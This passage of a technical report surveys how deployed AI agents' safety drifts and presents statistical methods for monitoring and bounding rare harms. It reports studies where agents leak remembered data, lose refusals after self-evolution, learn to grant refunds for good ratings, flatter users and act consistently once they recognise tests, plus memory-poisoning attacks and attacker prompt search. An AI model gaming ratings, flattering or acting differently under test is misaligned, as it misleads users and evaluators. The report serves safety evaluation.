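An agent with persistent memory can change without any update because its memory keeps growing. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how this growth affects harm in *Remembering More, Risking More*. They saved a copy of an office assistant's memory after every 200 interactions and gave each copy the same 40 harmless requests. They counted a violation only if the response was unsafe, the same model without memory responded safely, and the unsafe content came from memory. For example, an assistant in a medical practice might include one patient's records in a reply to another patient.

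In simulated offices, the violation rate rose to between 30% and 50% for several memory designs that search widely through old records, but stayed at roughly 10% to 20% for a design that favors recent ones. Most of the increase remained when the researchers shuffled the stored interactions, so it depended more on what the memory contained than on the order of events. The 40 requests came from a set that had already caused violations in a pilot, so these are not rates to expect in deployment. The rates were lower with randomly chosen requests, but they also rose. As with inherited drift, tests from a clean start would miss these violations.

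Replacing the model can damage a memory that the old model built. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested factual recall over 50 sessions and replaced the model at session 30. In one memory design that repeatedly rewrites its own contents, the replacement lowered recall by up to 64 percentage points compared with a run that kept the old model. Designs that store the original passages lost almost no recall. If a lost fact were a restriction, such as a folder the agent must not share, the update would have removed a safeguard that tests of the new model alone would not cover. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that maintaining a memory can change a fact's attribution and permitted use, so a confidential fact might stay in memory without the label marking it confidential.

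Some agents also learn from experience or rewrite their own procedures. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent distill strategies from three rounds of software tasks. With these strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The comparison doesn't show whether the strategies themselves or simply more text about coding caused the decline. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

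In another test, an automatic search rewrote an agent's workflow to improve its coding scores, and its refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow, which looked harmless, only generated three answers and combined them. The combining step could favor the most detailed answer even when it was also the most harmful.

Safety can decline gradually or all at once. When Shao and colleagues trained models on data the models had generated themselves, safety fell slowly over 200 steps. In a simulated customer-service agent, safety stayed stable for 50 rounds and collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. The first 50 rounds showed no trend that would have let an evaluator predict the collapse. The timing comes from one simulation with ten test queries per checkpoint, so in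 another run safety might collapse earlier, later or not at all.

*No Reset* (2026) measured task success and found that how much accuracy agents lost when they were not reset between tasks depended on the model. Training in persistent sessions reduced these losses. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) cautions that research on memory risks does not establish how common memory-related failures are in deployed systems.

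### Users and attackers who adapt

The requests a system receives can also change. Al-Tawaha and colleagues replayed 1,867 emails from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, from the period leading up to its collapse. The running total of violations rose even for an agent without memory, which they attribute to growing email volume and more sensitive topics. The total would rise even if the rate of violations per email stayed constant, so that rate would be better evidence. But they are right to warn that an evaluator who blamed the whole rise on memory would be wrong.

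Attackers are harder to forecast because they choose their inputs in response to what works. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards. A test with 1,000 random prompts has about a 10% chance of finding such a prompt. An attacker who tries 10,000 random prompts has a 63% chance, and can then reuse the successful prompt until someone blocks it. The harm rate in that attacker's runs rises from 0.01% to nearly 100% without any change in the model.

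An attack can also affect an agent after the attacker is gone. *MemHarmBench* (2026) exposes agents to malicious instructions, removes the source, and gives the agents a legitimate task in a new session with their memory intact. The agents often completed the task normally while making critical decisions that served the attacker.

Users can change the system as well as the requests it receives. According to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's forum, the April 2025 update added a training signal based on user feedback, which probably made the flattery worse. The refund agent learned from ratings in a similar way, and in both cases users rewarded behavior that did not serve them or the business.

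### Reliability growth

Software engineers have long modeled failure rates that change as they repair a program. In the model that Goel and Okumoto published in 1979, a program starts with an expected $a$ faults. Each has a constant chance $b$ per unit of time of causing a failure, after which engineers remove it. If $m(t)$ is the expected number of failures by time $t$, new failures arrive in proportion to the faults that remain:

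$$\frac{dm}{dt}=b\,(a-m),\qquad\text{so}\qquad m(t)=a\,(1-e^{-bt}).$$

The failure rate is $ab\,e^{-bt}$. With $a=20$ faults and $b=0.1$ per week, it falls from 2 failures per week at the start to 0.1 at week 30.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* derives this model as a limit of its agent chains when failures are rare. But the forecast also holds only if repairs introduce no new faults and usage stays the same. A repair to a language model often changes weights or instructions that affect all of its behavior. Kaplan cites findings that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, and that training on insecure code can cause harmful answers to unrelated questions.

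If each repair introduces an average of $c$ new faults like the old ones, the failure rate becomes $ab\,e^{-b(1-c)t}$. For the same program:

| New faults per repair | Expected failures in the first five weeks | Failures per week at week 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 8.8 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.2 | 10.5 | 3.6 |

The counts for the first five weeks are too close to tell apart, because chance alone would move each by about three in either direction. But by week 30 the failure rates differ by a factor of 36. An evaluator who fits the original model to early data and assumes perfect repairs could predict that a system will be safe when it is getting worse.

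Evidence from successive model releases is mixed. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to four models and their successors. They report that harmful responses rose by 8 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and by 10 points from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5, but fell in the Pixtral and Qwen families. However, the rates they give for individual models imply larger increases for GPT and Claude and no improvement for Qwen, so the sizes of the changes are unreliable. The prompts also predate the newer models, and real attackers would have written new ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found more stability. On one benchmark, unsafe outputs stayed below 0.12% from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and refusal behavior varied less within model families than between them.

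### How long a change goes unnoticed

*Change-point detection* looks for the moment when data stop fitting the old rate. A standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running score of the evidence for a new rate $p_1$ over the old rate $p_0$:

$$C_n=\max(0,\;C_{n-1}+s_n),$$

where $s_n$ is $\ln(p_1/p_0)$ after a harmful run and $\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$ after a clean one. For a rise from 0.1% to 2%, a harmful run adds 3.0 points and a clean one subtracts 0.019. If the alarm sounds at 4 points, one harmful run isn't enough, but two within about 100 runs are.

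At the old rate, this rule gives a false alarm about once in 11,000 runs. After the rise to 2%, the alarm takes an average of 107 runs to sound, and about two of those runs cause harm. The opening example has only 100 runs after the update, so there would be a 40% chance of no alarm. If the monitor detects only half of the harmful runs, the average delay grows to about 250 runs, about five of them harmful. A smaller rise would take far longer to detect, about 3,100 runs if the rate only doubled to 0.2%.

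This is too late for harms that must not happen even once, so an alternative is to watch for changes in the system itself. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" every hour and record the probabilities it assigns to the first token of its reply. They compare the averages of two successive 24-hour windows and report a change if the difference is large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean. This can reveal an update within about a day, before any harm occurs, and costs about $0.14 per endpoint per year. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities. The method also doesn't show whether a change is dangerous, and it cannot detect a growing memory or a new attack.

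Once evaluators know about an update, they can give both versions the same requests. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring how often the type of outcome changes, for instance from refusing to answering, but notes that this misses harmful changes within an answer. Responses also differ by chance, so Kaplan first measures how much two samples from the same version differ. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which the paper takes as a sign of a silent change. Without repeated runs on each day, ordinary randomness explains the result equally well.

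Kaplan's method reliably detects shifts of a few percentage points, which is useful for refusals but far too coarse for rare harms. An evaluator would need about 23,500 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

### Rules for retesting

After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic committed to running a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the tool's system prompt. It also promised longer trial periods and gradual release for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence. According to the summary of OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o incident, problems with a model's behavior can now block a launch, and OpenAI has added an early testing phase. Both companies adopted these rules after their existing tests failed to stop a bad update. The rules are based on the assumption that updates can change behavior, but neither company has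 shown that its new tests would catch the next such change.

Chauvin and colleagues write that regulators assess compliance at the start and then assume that the provider will keep serving the same model. They cite a paper on auditing for this, not any regulation. Their measurements support the assumption for some providers over a few months and contradict it for others.

The companies' commitments also apply only when the developer changes something. They would not require a retest of an agent that has stored six months of customer records or learned that refunds earn good ratings. An evaluator could address this by stating the conditions a result covers, including the model version, system prompt, reasoning setting and largest memory tested, and requiring a new test when a deployment falls outside them.

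## Safety bounds that do not need independence or constant rates

Even when a deployment stays within the conditions of its test, the evaluator has to estimate risk from a finite number of runs. If none of $n$ runs failed, the usual estimate is the *rule of three*, which puts the failure rate at no more than about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a series of operations without complications as proof of safety.

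The rule extends the earlier calculation for 1,000 clean runs to any number of runs. If the failure rate is $p$, the probability that $n$ runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n\le e^{-pn}$, which is below 5% once $pn$ exceeds $\ln 20\approx 3$. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to safety benchmarks. Excluding a harm rate of 1% takes 299 clean prompts, fewer than the 520 in the benchmark AdvBench. Such tests cannot feasibly exclude rare harms, since even 100,000 clean trials only halve the odds that the harm rate is 14 in a million rather than 7 in a million.

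The rule of three makes several assumptions:

- Every run has the same chance of failure. Otherwise there is no single $p$ to bound.
- One run's outcome carries no information about another's. If a session has a 10% chance of a configuration fault that makes every answer harmful, 1,000 answers in that session are all clean 90% of the time, and the rule's limit of 0.3% is far too low.
- The evaluator notices every failure. A monitor that catches half of them doubles the limit to $6/n$.
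- The evaluator counts every run. Stopping early while the record is clean does no harm, but someone who restarts the count after each failure will eventually get 1,000 clean runs in a row from almost any system.
- Future runs resemble the tested ones, including in length.

Several methods relax the first two assumptions. None of them repairs a faulty monitor or a selective count.

### Adding up the risk of each step

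The *union bound* needs no assumption about dependence. If $p_i$ is the chance of a failure at step $i$, then

$$P(\text{any failure in } n \text{ steps})\le p_1+p_2+\dots+p_n,$$

because the right side counts every run that fails at least once. An agent with a 0.01% chance of a harmful act at each of 100 steps causes harm in at most 1% of runs. With independent steps the figure would be 0.995%, and if all the harmful acts fell in the same runs it would be 0.01%.

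The bound can be far too high when failures cluster, and it is useless once the sum reaches 1. Over 10,000 such steps, it gives 100%, compared with 63% under independence. For given step probabilities, assuming independence can understate the chance of at least one failure by at most a factor of about 1.6, which is roughly the gap in this example. The harder problem is finding the step probabilities, since a ten-step test provides none for step 5,000.

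Bounding the sum of several failure rates directly gives a tighter limit than adding their separate confidence limits. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining limits from the rule of three makes the result even more conservative. Suppose an evaluator tests for leaks, deletions and unauthorized payments in three separate sets of 1,000 independent runs and observes none. The 95% limit for each rate is 0.3%, and the three limits add up to 0.9%. But if the three rates add up to $s$, the chance of observing no failures in any of the tests is at most $e^{-1000s}$, so the 95% limit on $s$ is only 0.3%.

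### Putting doubt about independence into the calculation

In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) argue that an assessor does not have to decide whether runs are independent. They use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts from a complete probability distribution over the unknown failure rate. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs and then reports the lowest confidence after the test that any distribution compatible with those beliefs gives.

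Their model is the two-state chain behind the effective sample size, written with $x$ for the failure rate and $\lambda$ for the chance that a failure follows a failure. The chance of $n$ clean runs is

$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

When $\lambda=x$, the runs are independent and the chance of a clean record is $(1-x)^n$. When $\lambda=1$, every run repeats the first, so the chance is $1-x$ however long the test. An AI system could behave in nearly this way. Kaur points out that a model might recognize that it is being tested and follow a single policy throughout, in which case more prompts would add little information.

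Suppose an assessor is confident to degree $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $\epsilon$, gives positive dependence a probability $\varphi\le 1-\theta$, and rules out negative dependence, which hardly matters when no run fails. The lowest confidence that the rate is below a required limit $b$ is then

$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+\varphi(1-b)+(1-\theta-\varphi)(1-b)^n}.$$

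The table uses $b$ = 1 in 10,000 and $\theta$ = 75%. In the first two columns of results, $\epsilon$ is 1 in 100,000, as in an example by Salako and Zhao. In the last column, $\epsilon$ is zero, so the assessor is 75% confident that the system never fails.

| Clean runs | No doubt about independence | 1% doubt | 1% doubt, system may be faultless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
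| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96.5% | 98.7% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 34% | 98.7% |

With 1% doubt, confidence rises, peaks and then falls, even though every run was clean. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and independent runs would probably have failed by run 500,000. A clean record that long therefore begins to favor the explanation that the test was unlikely to reveal a failure, perhaps because the tasks were too easy or the monitor was broken. Salako and Zhao prove that confidence eventually falls to zero whenever the assessor gives positive dependence any nonzero probability and rules out a perfect system. If the assessor allows that the system may be perfect, confidence levels off at $\theta/(\theta+(1-b)\varphi)$.

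A small doubt about independence can greatly weaken a safety bound. In Salako and Zhao's calculation for 100,000 clean runs, the 99% limit on the failure rate is 0.0047% under independence, but 10% with a prior doubt about independence of only 0.35%. More clean runs won't fix this, but evidence about the test can. For example, an evaluator could plant known failures to see whether the monitor catches them. A few real failures also help because they show that the runs do not all repeat the first one, although each failure means that much more testing is needed.

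The method replaces independence with a weaker assumption. It still holds $x$ and $\lambda$ constant, so it does not account for software updates or any rise in risk during a session, as Salako and Zhao acknowledge.

### Letting each run's risk depend on the past

A different approach drops both independence and the constant rate. Let $p_i$ now be the chance that run $i$ fails, given everything that happened before it. Define a score that starts at 1, equals

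$$M_n=e^{\,p_1+p_2+\dots+p_n}$$

while no run has failed, and drops to zero at the first failure. The next run multiplies the score by $e^{p_{n+1}}$ with probability $1-p_{n+1}$ and by zero otherwise. Since $(1-p)e^{p}\le 1$, the score never grows on average, whatever the history. Probability theorists call such a process a supermartingale (a *martingale* if its expected value stays exactly the same). Ville's inequality, which *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) uses for similar bounds, limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. With 95% probability, then, for as long as the record stays clean,

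$$\frac{p_1+p_2+\dots+p_n}{n}<\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac3n.$$

This bound gives the same number as the rule of three, under much weaker assumptions. Freedman (1973), in *Another Note on the Borel-Cantelli Lemma and the Strong Law*, proved the general principle that the number of dependent events that occur tends to stay close to the sum of their conditional probabilities.

The bound is compatible with the conservative Bayesian result because the two concern different quantities. In the session with a 10% chance of a configuration fault, the first answer has a 10% chance of being harmful. If it is clean, the later answers have no chance of being harmful, so the average chance of harm over 1,000 answers is 0.01%, which is within the 0.3% bound. The next session still has a 10% chance of being faulty. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (2022) makes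 the same distinction between the average over all the ways an experiment could have gone and the average over the trials that took place. When trials are dependent, its intervals cover the second average.

A small change to the score allows for failures. If each failure divides the score by $e^2$ instead of setting it to zero, and the growth between failures is slightly slower to compensate, the average chance after $s$ failures is at most about

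$$\frac{3.5+2.3\,s}{n}.$$

One failure in 1,000 runs gives a limit of 0.58%, compared with 0.47% from the standard calculation for independent runs.

Part of that difference comes from letting evaluators look at the results at any time. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) define a *confidence sequence* as a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, *all* contain their targets. An evaluator can check after every run and stop for any reason, which would invalidate ordinary intervals. They estimate that this flexibility less than doubles the interval's width. The target is again the average conditional chance over the runs so far, and may change from run to run. Their simplest formula is a poor choice for rare harms, because for 1,000 pass-or-fail results it gives a margin of 6.5 percentage points even if no run failed.

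*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses a related score to control errors among the answers a language model releases while its training continues. The guarantee holds for each deployment separately and at every moment, so a burst of early failures counts even if the average later improves.

### Why no bound reaches past the evidence

Suppose agent A has a 0.1% chance of causing harm at every step. Agent B behaves the same way for 100 steps but always causes harm at step 101, perhaps because its software deletes the oldest instructions from the context at that point. An evaluator watches runs of 100 steps and wants an upper limit on the chance of harm at step 101.

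For agent B, the only correct limit is 100%. A method that is right 95% of the time must therefore give 100% in at least 95% of tests on agent B. But the first 100 steps have the same probabilities for both agents, so the method must also give 100% in at least 95% of tests on agent A, and a limit of 100% is valid but useless. Even a million runs of 100 steps would not help, because the two agents differ only after step 100.

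The same argument applies to any later step, longer run or new deployment. A forecast needs an assumption that links it to the data, but a weak assumption can be enough. After 1,000 independent clean runs of 100 steps, the chance of harm in the first 100 steps is at most 0.3%. If the next 100 steps are at most twice as risky, the union bound limits the chance of harm in a 200-step run to 0.9%. Checkpoints and paired task lengths can test such an assumption, but only up to the longest run tested. Engineers can sometimes make the assumption true by design. If software ends the run after 100 steps and restores everything the agent can read or change, step 101 starts under the same conditions as step 1.

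Methods that make claims about the future contain a link of this kind. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, bound the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed. Developers can stop testing whenever this bound is low enough. The basic method makes the link by assuming that sessions are independent draws from a fixed distribution of uses. An extension allows the test tasks to differ from those in deployment in a known way. With a fixed distribution, the chance of a new kind of failure can only fall as testing goes on, but it can rise again if users find new uses after launch. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fixed distribution as hard to justify in deployment, since users adapt to earlier answers and tools create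 feedback loops.

### When a constant rate is good enough

A false assumption can still give the better forecast when data are scarce. Suppose an AI gets 4% of answers wrong early in a session and 6% wrong late in it, and an evaluator has 100 answers from each period. Estimating the late rate from the late answers alone gives a typical error of 2.4 percentage points. Pooling all 200 answers, as if the rate were constant, gives an estimate that is 1 point too low on average, but its typical error is only 1.8 points. With 1,000 answers from each period, the separate estimate is more accurate, with a typical error of 0.75 points compared with 1.1 for the pooled one.

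Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues found the same tradeoff in their two simulated data sets. When outcomes were independent, their hidden-state model's estimate of reliability was off by 2.2 points, compared with 0.8 for the model that assumes independence. When outcomes were strongly dependent, the hidden-state model was off by 0.06 points and the other model by 0.75. The exact sizes of these errors mean little because there was only one data set of each kind.

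Choosing the most pessimistic model does not solve the problem either. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that conservative limits can lead to bad decisions, and advise analysts to be "candid" rather than conservative. Suppose an old agent caused harm in 10 of 10,000 runs and a new agent in none of 300. An operator who compares the old agent's rate of 0.1% with the new agent's upper limit of 1% will keep the old agent, even if all other evidence suggests that the new one is safer.

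A practical rule is to keep the constant rate unless a plausible departure from it would change the decision. Suppose tests of $L$ steps limit the chance of harm to $q$, the deployment lasts $T$ steps, and the operator tolerates a total risk of $r$. If each later block of $L$ steps is at most $c$ times as risky as that limit, the union bound gives a total of $q+cq(T/L-1)$. This reaches $r$ when

$$c=\frac{r-q}{q\,(T/L-1)}.$$

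With $q=0.3\%$ from 1,000 clean runs of 100 steps, a deployment of 1,000 steps and a tolerated risk of 5%, the break-even value is 1.7. Assuming a constant rate gives a total of 3%, so the evaluator would approve the deployment. But the hazard of duplicate-recognition errors in Serval's ledger task rose about sixfold within a run, and a similar rise in harm would raise the bound well above 5%. The evaluator should then test longer runs or have the agent restarted more often. If the operator could tolerate a risk of 30%, the break-even value would be 11, and even a sixfold rise would not change the decision.
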